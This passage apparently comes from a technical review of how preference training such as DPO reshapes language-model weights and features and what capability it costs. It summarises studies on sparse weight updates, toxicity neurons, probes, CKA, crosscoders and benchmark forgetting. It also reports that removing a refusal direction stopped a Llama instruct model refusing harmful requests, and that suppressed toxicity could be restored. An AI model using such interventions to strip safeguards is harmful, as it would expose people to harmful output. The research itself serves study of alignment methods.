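| DPO after SFT on both chosen and rejected responses | 8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| DPO with the gate | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

The gate reversed the fall in the likelihood of chosen responses and nearly eliminated the fall for unrelated ones, which supports the claim that pushing down unlikely text causes much of the damage. IPO and Cal-DPO achieved most of this improvement without a gate, so the lack of a finite minimum in the loss seems to matter too. But this doesn't fully explain the damage, because Razin and colleagues also found displacement with IPO in their single-prompt experiments.

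A smaller margin alone doesn't explain the improvement either. Ren and Sutherland's proposed remedy, SFT on both responses, left a margin close to the gate's, but the log-probabilities of the chosen responses fell as far as they did under ordinary DPO. In the original test on Qwen1.5-1.8B, the same remedy had produced better answers. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred them to the baseline's in 69% of comparisons, and Claude did in 60%. So a model's answers can improve even when the log-probabilities of its chosen responses might not.

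The gate also slows the growth of the margin, which keeps *k* larger for longer and so strengthens the push on the chosen response. This side effect complicates the interpretation. Mouiche and Bahi also had judges compare the models' responses in pairs, but we can't tell from these comparisons or the output probabilities whether the improvement comes from the head, the features or both.

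## What changes inside models after preference training

Researchers study what preference training does to features by comparing models' weights and hidden states before and after training. These comparisons suggest that the weights change little and that models keep most of what they represented before, though some features change direction. None of the comparisons directly tests whether features move unevenly in the way the classifier theory predicts.

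### How many weights change

Even with full fine-tuning, preference training changes relatively few weights. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared ten pairs of public models from before and after training, covering seven algorithms. Between 4% and 32% of the weights had changed, compared with 85% to 94% in the SFT stages they examined. The table shows eight of the ten pairs.

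| Algorithm | Model after training | Weights changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Tülu 3 8B | 18.6 |
| DPO | Tülu 3 70B | 4.8 |
| KTO | Eurus 7B | 4.0 |
| KTO | Llama 3 8B | 18.8 |
| SimPO | Llama 3 8B | 13.5 |
| ORPO | Mistral 7B | 23.1 |
| GRPO | DeepSeekMath 7B | 31.5 |
| GRPO | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 14.0 |

The two DeepSeek models were trained with rewards for correct answers, not with preferences. The changed weights are spread almost evenly across the layers and matrices, except for the small normalization layers, which hardly change.

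Rounding may account for some of this by hiding small changes in many of the weights counted as unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues count a weight as unchanged if it moves by less than 10⁻⁵, but the models store weights in bfloat16, which has only two to three significant digits. A bfloat16 weight near 0.02 can change only in increments of about 0.0001. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the Adam optimizer moves a weight by roughly 10⁻⁶ per step, so the saved weight changes only after about 60 steps in the same direction.

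Mukherjee and colleagues think few weights change mainly because the training responses resemble what the model would write anyway. When they fine-tuned a model on its own correct answers, using the ordinary SFT loss, only about 9% of the weights changed. When DPO used data unlike anything from an earlier SFT stage, over 90% changed. The KL penalty made almost no difference, since GRPO changed 30.2% of the weights with it and 31.2% without it. Some of these comparisons rely on public checkpoints, whose training may have differed in other ways.

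The updates are sparse but not low-rank. On average, the matrix of changes in each layer has more than 99% of the highest rank possible. A sparse update can have full rank. For example, changing only the diagonal of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix alters about 0.02% of its entries but gives a full-rank update. Rank counts a tiny change in some direction the same as a large one, so a few directions could still account for most of the update.

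A sparse update can still distort features. In the two-layer example with one feature, training changed the weight *b₁* but not *b₂*, and changing only one of them caused the error on the unfamiliar input. One has to look at the hidden states an update produces to know what it does.

### How DPO suppresses toxic text

The most detailed work of this kind concerns toxicity. It looks at the neurons of the feed-forward layers. Each neuron *i* has a key vector *kᵢ* and a value vector *vᵢ*, and the layer adds

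$$\sum_i m_i v_i,\qquad m_i = f(k_i\cdot x)$$

to the hidden state, where *x* is the vector that enters the layer and *f* is a nonlinear function. The key determines when the neuron is active, and the value determines what it then contributes. Some value vectors raise the scores of insults and swear words.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, located such neurons in GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019. They trained a linear probe that recognized toxic comments from the final layer's hidden states with 94% accuracy, and looked for the value vectors closest in direction to the probe. They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations of Wikipedia sentences. On 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

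The toxic value vectors remained after DPO, and every parameter vector in the model, including these, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before DPO. (The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) But many small changes in earlier layers added up to an offset that moved the hidden state out of the region where the toxic neurons become active. DPO had bypassed the model's ability to write toxic text without removing it, and Lee and colleagues could restore the toxicity with a small adjustment to the trained model.

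Later work found that these neurons explain only a small part of the effect. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the analysis on GPT-2 Medium and three newer models. They used activation patching, running the original model with chosen neurons set to their average activations after DPO. Patching the 256 most toxic neurons reproduced 23.9% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, 3.1% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B. When they patched only neurons that promote recognizably toxic words, the shares ranged from 0.4% to 20%.

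The rest of the feed-forward effect is spread over all the neurons. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of them contributed less along the probe's toxicity direction, while the others contributed more. These opposing changes largely cancel, leaving a net fall in toxicity. When Yang and colleagues patched all the neurons that had contributed less, they got 85% of DPO's effect in Llama and about 120% in GPT-2. Patching can have a larger effect than DPO because it leaves out the neurons that contributed more. It also harmed ordinary text more than DPO did. Patching reduced the overlap between GPT-2's continuations of Wikipedia sentences and the originals from 0.193 to 0.170 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas DPO left this score almost unchanged.

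Whether such an offset is distortion depends on which inputs it affects. If training adds the same vector to every hidden state, the differences between inputs don't change, and adding a constant to each of the head's scores would compensate. If training adds the vector only for some inputs, a head that fits those inputs may no longer fit the rest. Lee and colleagues saw the shift on prompts from a different source than the training prompts, so it isn't confined to familiar prompts, whereas in the linear theory it would be. But the hidden states in both studies came only from prompts that provoke toxic text. Measuring the shift on arithmetic problems, for example, would show how far it extends.

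### Probes, CKA and crosscoders

Tracing toxicity neuron by neuron takes a lot of work and covers only one trait. Three broader methods compare the features of two models as a whole, but each can miss distortion.

Fitting a new linear probe to a model's features after preference training tests whether a linear classifier can still read a property from them. Applying the old probe to the new features tests whether the property is still encoded along the same direction. Rotation of the features doesn't affect the first test, because the new probe is fitted to the rotated features. Neither test shows whether the model uses the property when it generates text.

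Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Trivedi and colleagues used on image classifiers, needs no labels. Let *X* be a matrix with one row per input that holds the features before training, and let *Y* hold the features of the same inputs afterward, both with the average row subtracted. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\;\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where *‖·‖_F* is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. An equivalent way to compute it is to make a table for each model of the dot products between every pair of inputs, and take the cosine between the two tables. A rotation applied to all the features changes none of these dot products, which is why CKA ignores it.

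The table below illustrates what this means for distortion, using one positive and one negative review of each kind from the earlier film and restaurant example. The last column is the accuracy of a new probe fitted to all four.

| Change to the features | CKA, films only | CKA, restaurants only | CKA, all reviews | New probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All turn by 90° | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Only films turn by 90° | 1 | 1 | 0.43 | 100% |
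| Restaurant reviews collapse | 1 | undefined | 0.38 | 75% |

The middle row shows feature distortion, which the new probe doesn't detect. CKA doesn't detect it either when computed separately for each kind of review, because each group has only rotated within itself. CKA does detect it when computed on a mixture of the two groups. A probe fitted to the film reviews also detects it, because that probe gets every restaurant review wrong.

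CKA also depends mostly on the directions in which the features vary a lot. If the features vary five times as much along one direction as along another, deleting the second direction completely still leaves a CKA of 0.9992. A property that depends on a low-variance direction could therefore disappear with little effect on the score.

Crosscoders try to compare features one at a time. They build on sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of vectors and rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few of them. The hope is that each dictionary entry corresponds to something a person could name. A crosscoder learns paired dictionaries for two models, so that every entry has one vector *w_b* in the original model and another, *w_a*, in the trained one. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, classify entries by the angle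 between the two vectors and by the ratio

$$\rho=\frac{\|w_a\|}{\|w_b\|+\|w_a\|}$$

An entry with *ρ* near 0 exists only in the original model, one near 1 exists only in the trained model, and one at 0.5 is equally strong in both. A large angle means training has redirected the entry.

Unlike CKA, this method counts rotation as change, so a harmless rotation of the whole space would make every entry appear to change direction. It also misses whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Because the crosscoder is trained to use few entries at a time, it may split a shared feature into two that each seem to belong to only one model.

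### Six algorithms on three models

Sinha and colleagues applied probes and crosscoders to six algorithms: PPO, DPO, SimPO, ORPO, KTO and GRPO. They started from three open models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and trained each on versions of UltraFeedback. They applied LoRA only to the attention matrices, so the feed-forward weights did not change.

Their probe takes the difference between the hidden states at the end of a chosen and a rejected response, subtracted in either order, and predicts which order was used. They fitted new probes at every layer of each trained model. The table gives the probe accuracy at the best layer, in percent, followed by the score on MT-Bench, where another language model grades the answers.

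| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 84.4 / 6.33 | 89.0 / 7.35 | 76.6 / 4.84 |
| DPO | 80.3 / 6.45 | 84.7 / 7.39 | 76.7 / 4.70 |
| ORPO | 78.6 / 2.12 | 85.4 / 5.41 | 76.9 / 4.70 |
| KTO | 95.8 / 6.31 | 97.0 / 7.28 | 92.2 / 4.70 |
| GRPO | 94.6 / 6.36 | 94.8 / 7.35 | 81.8 / 4.69 |
| PPO | 84.7 / 6.23 | 89.0 / 7.37 | 76.6 / 4.94 |
| SimPO | 84.6 / 6.62 | 89.1 / 7.33 | 76.6 / 4.59 |

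KTO and GRPO made preferences easier to read from the features in all three models. PPO and SimPO changed almost nothing. DPO and ORPO made preferences harder to read in Llama and Qwen, by roughly four to six points, but not in SmolLM.

These changes have little to do with how well the models answer. DPO lowered Llama's probe accuracy by about four points, but its MT-Bench score rose slightly. ORPO lowered probe accuracy by about six points, and the score collapsed. In Qwen, DPO reduced probe accuracy a little more than ORPO did, yet only the ORPO model got much worse at answering. KTO has the best probe accuracy in every case but always scores slightly below the starting model, though with 80 graded turns per model, differences of a tenth of a point probably mean nothing. If capability fell because features encoded preferences less clearly, DPO should have reduced it substantially here too.

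ORPO's collapse may not be due to ORPO itself. Sinha and colleagues trained it with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, ten times the rate for DPO, SimPO and KTO, so the comparison confounds the loss function with the learning rate. The higher rate can't be the only cause, though, because SmolLM did not collapse at that rate.

KTO's gains also call for some caution because its probe may have had an easier task. Each probe used response pairs from the version of UltraFeedback that its method was trained on, and KTO's version labels single responses instead of pairs. That doesn't explain the result for GRPO, which used the same version as PPO and still scored ten points higher in Llama. Sinha and colleagues attribute KTO's effect to its heavier penalty on bad responses, but their listed settings give good and bad responses the same weight, which makes this explanation doubtful.

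Sinha and colleagues used crosscoders and a sparse autoencoder to study how DPO and ORPO change a model's features. In all cases, the crosscoders classified most of the original model's features as preserved in some form. After ORPO, many shared features were weaker. One highly active feature, tracked with a sparse autoencoder, became much less active in Llama and Qwen, though not in SmolLM. After DPO, more of the shared features had rotated, and the researchers conclude that this rotation made preferences harder to read.

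A rotation shared by all the features can't explain the drop in accuracy, since a new probe would adapt to it. Either some features must have turned relative to others, or the preference signal must have become weaker compared with everything else in the hidden state. Uneven rotation would be close to the distortion theory. But the probe's accuracy fell on pairs from the same source as the training data. Under the theory, most of the harm should appear on unfamiliar data, which this experiment didn't include.

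The crosscoder results are also fragile. By the end of training, 94% to 97% of the dictionary entries were dead, meaning they never became active, and up to 31% of the variance in the hidden states remained unexplained. In 17 of the 18 crosscoders, an entry counted as existing only in the trained model if *ρ* was above 0.5. Since 0.5 is the value for a feature that is equally strong in both models, a feature that became slightly stronger would count as new. The exception, ORPO on Llama, used a cutoff of 0.78, so the methods weren't all compared by the same rule. The sparse autoencoders are also small if they have the 4,096 entries that Sinha and colleagues report, but the features they follow have numbers as high as 15,132, so the actual size is unclear.

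Sinha and colleagues started from instruct versions of Llama and Qwen, which had already been through post-training, so all their results measure the effect of another round rather than the step from a pretrained model to an assistant. They also ran no causal tests, such as changing a feature and watching the output, so their results show how the features differ after training but not which differences affect what the model writes.

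### Two studies of reasoning training

Two other 2026 studies measured how reinforcement learning for reasoning changes features, and their results at first seem to disagree. In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 3 to 24 billion parameters on about 27 billion tokens of mostly mathematics, code and science, then applied reinforcement learning in the same subjects. For three of the models, they used three kinds of input to compare hidden states from before and after reinforcement learning. CKA was always above 0.998.

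The weights also changed very little. In Granite-3.3, an 8-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning changed the weights by a total of about 0.03% of their size, compared with 17.5% for the previous training stage. About 5% of the weights changed by more than 1%. Runwal and colleagues found almost the same pattern when they applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, but its reasoning improved much less. So the size and location of a weight change are weak evidence of what the model gains from it.

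*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) found much larger changes in Qwen3-0.6B. The study averaged the model's hidden states over 200 reasoning problems and over 200 factual questions, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction that separates the two groups. Nabi computed this direction in the original model and in a public version that someone else had trained with GRPO on grade-school mathematics problems. The cosine between the two directions averaged 0.45 over the 28 layers, which corresponds to an angle of about 63°, and fell as low as 0.17 in the middle layers.

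The two groups remained about as easy to tell apart, with the best new probe scoring 99.75% before training and 99.5% afterward. This may be partly because the task is easy, since a classifier based only on which words occur in the prompt reached 96%. Estimation error probably explains some, but not most, of the change in direction, since two ways of estimating the direction within the original model gave results with an average cosine similarity of 0.85.

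Both results can be true in several ways. The mathematically simplest is that all the features in a layer rotate together by 63°, which leaves CKA at 1 and lets a new probe work as well as before, but lowers the cosine to 0.45. This isn't the most plausible explanation, because each transformer layer adds to the vector it receives. The early layers of Nabi's two models were nearly identical, so a later layer would have to rotate the vector even though its earlier contents are carried forward unchanged.

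A second possibility is that the direction between reasoning and factual questions accounts for a small share of the variance, so CKA would barely change if that direction did. This can't be the whole explanation either, because Nabi also compared the hidden states of each prompt directly, without using the labels, and their average cosine in the final layer was only 0.49. The most ordinary explanation is that the two studies looked at different models and training runs. The GRPO version of Qwen has no documented training history, and its training may have moved the features more.

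Whether the turn in the direction supports the distortion theory depends on its cause. The direction is the difference between two group averages, so it doesn't change if both groups shift by the same amount. It can turn if all the features rotate together, or if one group moves differently from the other. Nabi's setup could test the second case, because the training used problems from GSM8K, a mathematics dataset that also supplied some of the reasoning prompts. If those prompts had moved farther than the trivia questions, the change would be uneven in the way the theory predicts. But the study reports only the average movement over all 400 prompts.

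Neither study settles what preference training does. In both, the model learned from rewards for solving problems, using responses it had written itself. Mukherjee and colleagues link training on such responses to small changes in the weights, but DPO often uses responses from other models. Even if CKA scores stay high on each kind of input separately, there could still be a mismatch between the kinds, as the film and restaurant reviews show.

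### Knowledge, truthfulness, refusal and confidence

A more practical test is whether something found in the base model still works in the post-trained model. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests this for four properties, mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. It compares each of these base models with its official instruct version and with a version whose only post-training was SFT.

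Du and colleagues first examined factual knowledge. They gave a model a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced one hidden state with the one from the matching true statement about Paris. If the model's answer then moved from "false" toward "true", that layer and position must carry some of the relevant knowledge. Repeating this at every layer and position maps where the model stores the fact. In Llama, the maps for the base and trained models correlated at 0.98 or higher. This somewhat overstates the agreement, because the researchers set the lower half of the range to zero before comparing, and single positions still differed by as much as half of the full scale.

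Hidden states moved from the base model into the trained models almost always worked, but those moved from the trained models into the base model often failed. Post-training evidently added new ways of representing facts while keeping the old ones usable.

To find a direction for truthfulness, Du and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state for false statements from the average for true ones. The resulting directions were very similar in all three versions of Llama. The researchers then used the base model's direction as a probe on the instruct model, without refitting it, and compared it with the instruct model's own direction.

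| Statements about | Instruct model's own probe (%) | Base model's probe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7 | 95.9 |
| Spanish–English translations | 95.2 | 98.9 |
| Inventors | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| Animal classes | 98.8 | 96.5 |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2 | 95.1 |
| General facts | 82.5 | 80.9 |

Each row shows the result on a subject the probe wasn't fitted to. The old direction did as well as the new one on average, and adding it to the hidden states changed the instruct model's answers just as effectively. This is a stronger result than a good score from a new probe, because the old probe, like a fixed head, isn't refitted when the features change. If post-training had moved the features of some subjects much more than others along this direction, the old probe should have failed on some of them.

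For refusal, however, the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in the base model had a very low cosine similarity with the corresponding direction in the trained versions. Du and colleagues removed each direction from the Llama instruct model's hidden states when it received harmful requests, and added it when it received harmless ones. The table shows how often the model refused.

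| Source of the direction | Harmful requests, direction removed | Harmless requests, direction added |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct model | 1% | 100% |
| SFT model | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's refusal direction had almost no effect on the instruct model. It worked better in one respect in the SFT model, where adding it made the model refuse 85% of harmless requests. The base model refused only 21% of the harmful requests, so it may never have had a well-developed representation of refusal. If so, post-training built a new feature rather than distorting an old one.

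The pattern makes sense if post-training mostly changes what it targets, which includes refusal but not judgments such as whether Seattle is in France. But one can't attribute any of this to preference training in particular, because Du and colleagues compared base models with models that had been through SFT or a whole series of stages. Comparing the SFT and instruct versions of Llama doesn't isolate the effect of preference training either, because different developers trained them separately from the same base model.

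The study includes a rough comparison of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, because Du and colleagues collected facts that appear in the SFT data as well as general statements. In Llama, the map of where the model stores these facts was as stable as the other maps, with a correlation of 0.997 to 0.998 between the base model and the trained versions. If training had changed the model unevenly, we would expect larger differences for the familiar facts. This evidence is weak because the maps show where a fact matters in the model but not the features' directions.

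The last property was confidence, which often differs between a base model and its assistant version. Earlier research had identified "entropy neurons" in the last layer, which have large weights but hardly affect the ranking of the possible next tokens. They make the whole distribution sharper or flatter, much like a temperature setting. Du and colleagues found largely the same entropy neurons before and after post-training, with very similar weights, so the change in confidence must come from elsewhere in the network.

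## How much capability models lose

Changes to a model's weights and hidden states count toward the alignment tax only if the model gets worse at something. The measured losses range from under one point to 30 points, depending on the task, the training data and how researchers score the answers.

In an early example from 2022, Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT scored lower after PPO on four public tests: SQuAD and DROP for reading comprehension, HellaSwag for choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, and French-to-English translation. Mixing in updates on pretraining text reduced all four declines. The model then beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on the other three. In the same year, researchers at Anthropic reported that RLHF lowered the benchmark scores of small models but raised those of larger ones.

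### Answers lost and answers gained

Average scores can hide a lot of forgetting. If a model forgets the answers to 100 questions and learns the answers to 100 others, its accuracy stays the same. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compared models' answers to each question on 12 benchmarks before and after training. They count a question as forgotten if the model answered it correctly before and wrongly afterward, and as gained if the reverse happened.

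Some of these flips are luck, because a model that doesn't know an answer can guess right the first time and wrong the second. Write *a_pre* and *a_post* for the accuracy before and after training, and *k* for the number of options per question. The study estimates the share of questions that flip to wrong by chance as

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,\big(1-a_{\text{post}}\big)$$

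The fraction estimates how many of the original correct answers were lucky. With four options, there should be one lucky guess for every three wrong answers. Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on four-option questions, and 10% of the questions flip from right to wrong. The share of lucky answers is 20%/3, or 6.7%, and multiplying it by the later error rate of 30% gives 2%. The adjusted forgetting is then 10% minus 2%, or 8%. (The paper's prose says about 6% for this example, which its formula does not give.)

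The formula probably subtracts too little. Suppose training changes nothing, and the model scores 80% both times but guesses anew whenever it doesn't know the answer. It then knows 73.3% of the answers and guesses the other 26.7%. The probability that a guess is right the first time and wrong the second is 1/4 × 3/4, so 5% of all questions flip from right to wrong. The formula subtracts only 1.3%, which leaves 3.7% counted as forgetting even though the model forgot nothing. This happens because the formula uses the error rate on all questions, 20%, instead of the error rate on guessed questions, 75%.

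Real models seem to repeat many of their guesses, so the actual noise is smaller. Harmon and colleagues report that a further round of reinforcement learning left Intellect-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, almost unchanged. It still showed 1.3% forgetting and 1.4% gains, so differences of that size may be noise.

The study covers almost 30 combinations of models and training. The table gives the adjusted shares for six of them, as percentages of all questions.

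| Model after training | Kind of training | Forgotten, all subjects | Gained, all subjects | Forgotten, math | Gained, math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct 7B | General assistant | 8.2 | 11.0 | 4.2 | 19.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct 32B | General assistant | 6.7 | 8.2 | 4.5 | 15.9 |
| Llama-3.1-Instruct 8B | General assistant | 10.8 | 11.4 | 7.3 | 19.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | Reasoning | 9.3 | 15.4 | 3.3 | 35.0 |
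| QwQ 32B | Reasoning | 5.4 | 10.3 | 1.5 | 22.5 |
| Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | Reasoning about code | 17.7 | 6.7 | 16.6 | 10.4 |

The formula subtracts the same amount from forgetting and gains, so the difference between them is roughly the change in ordinary accuracy. Llama-3.1-Instruct's accuracy rose by less than one point, even though the model lost about a tenth of the answers. The gains outweigh the losses in most of these models, especially in mathematics, but not in the model trained on code.

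Forgetting was highest in the "culture" category, where Llama-3.1-Instruct lost 25.3% and gained 3.9%. But this category contains only two tests, one on sports and one on movie recommendations. Harmon and colleagues also grouped the tests partly by how similar their forgetting trends were, which makes the differences between categories look more orderly than they otherwise would. Among the general Qwen assistants, forgetting fell from 8.5% at 3 billion parameters to 6.7% at 32 billion.

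These numbers reflect the combined effect of each model's whole fine-tuning pipeline. The assistant versions of Qwen and Llama went through supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training, and the study does not separate their effects.

### Separating preference training from supervised fine-tuning

*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) tested SFT and DPO separately. The study took seven post-trained models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, and trained them further on legal or medical data mixed with general data, using SFT alone, DPO alone, or SFT followed by DPO.

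SFT lowered the average score across all measured capabilities by 12.7% from the starting model's. DPO lowered it by only 2.4% to 2.7%, even in a control run designed to rule out data differences as the explanation. DPO could also undo some of the damage from SFT. In the Llama models trained on legal data, instruction following was 13.5% below its starting level after SFT, but only 1.7% below after SFT and then DPO.

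This suggests that the losses attributed to preference training in studies of whole pipelines may come mostly from SFT. But the SFT figure may overstate how much capability SFT removes in a developer's original pipeline, because these models were already assistants, and training them on new example responses can replace carefully tuned behavior with something worse.

DPO can still cause a large loss of capability. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 43,835 helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human comparisons. They used no further SFT, so the whole loss comes from DPO. They also trained on a random 5% of the pairs and on 5% chosen by their own method.

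| Test | Before DPO | All pairs | Random 5% | Selected 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 68.78 | 66.22 | 68.22 | 68.46 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 80.55 | 70.68 | 80.20 | 78.48 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 83.62 | 81.57 | 83.11 | 82.85 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 66.46 | 62.80 | 59.15 | 64.63 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 84.91 | 76.27 | 83.17 | 85.60 |
| Average of the five tests | 76.86 | 71.51 | 74.77 | 76.00 |
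| Preference accuracy | 61.64 | 65.40 | 64.80 | 66.25 |

Training on all the pairs lowered scores by 5.35 points on average. Instruction following fell by about ten points and mathematics by about nine, while knowledge fell by less than three. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost only 2.31 points on the same data. Both runs made three passes over the data at five times the learning rate that *WildTrace* uses for preference training, so fewer passes and a lower learning rate would probably reduce the loss.

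The random subset lowered benchmark performance by 2.09 points but still produced 84% of the improvement in preference accuracy, the share of held-out pairs where the model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. Most of the drop comes from HumanEval. That test has only 164 problems, and the model solved 12 fewer of them, so the true loss could be smaller.

### Which preference pairs do the damage

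The selection method gives each pair three risk scores:

- The reference margin is the chosen response's average log-probability per token minus the rejected one's, according to the starting model. The risk rises as the margin moves away from zero in either direction. For Llama, it rises three times as fast on the positive side, where the model already favors the chosen response.
- The length difference is the number of tokens by which one response is longer than the other. Kim and colleagues argue that a large difference inflates the gradient without adding information about quality.
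- The similarity score measures how many words a pair shares with text from general benchmarks, giving rarer words more weight.

The method rescales each score to between 0 and 1, takes a weighted sum for each pair, and keeps the 5% of pairs with the lowest totals. With the helpfulness data, training on only these pairs reduced Llama's capability loss to 0.86 points and raised preference accuracy more than training on all the pairs did.

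To test the scores separately, Kim and colleagues divided the pairs into fifths by each score and trained a model on each fifth. Training on the fifth with the lowest margin risk lowered general capability by 0.08 points, while training on the fifth with the highest risk lowered it by 3.48. The highest-risk pairs also raised preference accuracy by only 1.75 points, compared with 3.33 for the lowest-risk pairs. The fifths are the same size, so these differences aren't due to the amount of data.

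The DPO gradient can help explain why models lose capability. It initially weights all pairs equally, so even pairs that provide little useful training signal change the model. When the model strongly favors a pair's rejected response, reversing that preference may require a large change.

The length difference had a smaller effect, with losses of 0.38 points in the lowest-risk fifth and 2.19 points in the highest-risk fifth. Word overlap with the benchmarks did not predict forgetting, but pairs with high overlap improved preference accuracy less.

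On a second set of pairs, about harmlessness, selecting pairs preserved capabilities only slightly better than sampling them at random. Llama lost 5.42 points when trained on all the pairs, 1.08 on a random 5% and 0.93 on the selected 5%, so most of the benefit came from training on less data. The selected pairs improved preference accuracy by 10.8 points, compared with 7.0 for the random ones.

### Losses that knowledge tests miss

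Thede and colleagues measured many things besides knowledge, including multilingual performance, refusals, response length and consistency over several turns of conversation. After training on legal data, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on a knowledge test and 0.7% higher on instruction following, but its multilingual score fell by 16.4%. The first two tests alone would not have shown this loss.

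DPO alone largely preserved knowledge in the legal runs, but it lowered multilingual scores by around 9% in some models. It also made the Llama models refuse unsafe requests less often, lowering their score for refusing them by 7.1%. SFT caused much larger changes. The Gemma models refused tasks with incomplete instructions more often, so their score for attempting those tasks fell by 54.9%. Their responses also became much shorter.

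A lower score on problems in other languages fits the usual meaning of the alignment tax better than shorter answers or more frequent refusals, which are not clearly losses of capability.

Among the Qwen assistants that Harmon and colleagues studied, larger models were consistently more stable, but that was not true in this comparison. Neither study covers the much larger commercial models, so it remains unclear how much capability those models lose.

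### Answer formats and false losses

An automatic scorer may treat a correct answer in an unexpected format as wrong. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) describes a case where this looked like a collapse in capability. Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B on 549 preference pairs, most of them about company filings, using DPO with average log-probabilities per token and an added SFT term on the chosen responses. Yuan applied LoRA to 8 of the 32 layers, so the trained parameters were only 0.034% of the total.

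The table gives the average accuracy over eight runs, with 160 questions per task. The starting model had already been through SFT, so the changes come from the preference stage, including its SFT term.

| Task | Required output | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | A filing's company, section and date | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 |
| Tool use | A function call in JSON, a structured data format | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 |
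| Routing | One of five labels for a request | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 |

Partway through training, extraction accuracy was 98.8% when Yuan accepted answers that differed from the expected answer only in form, as "1" differs from "Item 1". Strict matching, which counted these variants as errors, gave only 61.6%. Most of the unusual forms had disappeared by the end of training.

The routing loss is real. At the same midpoint, 19.6% of the outputs were not valid labels. The model typically invented labels in the right style, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". By the end, invalid labels had fallen to 10.6%, and the main error was now choosing the wrong valid label, which happened 25.8% of the time.

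Routing was already 8.6 points worse after 20 training steps of eight pairs each, so training very few parameters for a short time does not guarantee a small loss. The pairs included no examples of routing or extraction, yet only routing suffered, so a task's absence from the preference data does not guarantee a large loss. Extraction may have had an advantage because many of its questions covered the same companies and filing sections as the pairs. Most of the pairs also favored long analytical answers, which look nothing like routing's one-label replies. With only three tasks, Yuan can't tell which of these differences matters.

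Formatting also complicates the comparison of whole pipelines. Harmon and colleagues found that models trained on code sometimps put their answers inside Python programs, or replied with a number when the instructions asked for a letter. This probably accounts for part of the 17.7% forgetting in the code model above. The model may still know the answers as well as before, even though its replies are less useful to someone who needs a letter.

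The prompt also affects how much capability a model appears to lose. The researchers usually gave base models worked examples to teach the answer format. When they instead gave code-trained base models the same chat prompts as the assistants, the apparent forgetting was much larger.

### Preferences from one domain, tests from another

Most of these studies test skills that have little to do with the preference data, whereas the image experiments on feature distortion kept the task the same and changed the kind of input. Among studies of preference training, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) come closest to that design in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They trained language models with LoRA on preferences about summaries of Reddit posts, then tested the models' summaries of news articles. In a second experiment, they trained on preferences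 about engineering questions and tested on cooking questions.

Another language model compared each response with a human-written reference. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that Llama-3.1-8B won on the summarization task. All the training used Reddit data.

| Training | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| SFT | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| DPO (two runs, one with SFT first and one without) | 85.2–89.9 | 38.3–58.1 |
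| SFT, then PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 |

DPO produced the best Reddit summaries but scored 32 to 47 points lower on news than on Reddit. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to overfitting to cues specific to Reddit. PPO and GRPO, which train on the model's own responses, did better on news than either DPO run.

The gap arose because most of the improvement on familiar inputs did not carry over to news, not because the model got worse at summarizing news. Both DPO runs more than doubled the base model's win rate on news. In the CLIP experiments, by contrast, fine-tuning lowered accuracy on unfamiliar images below that of the original model.

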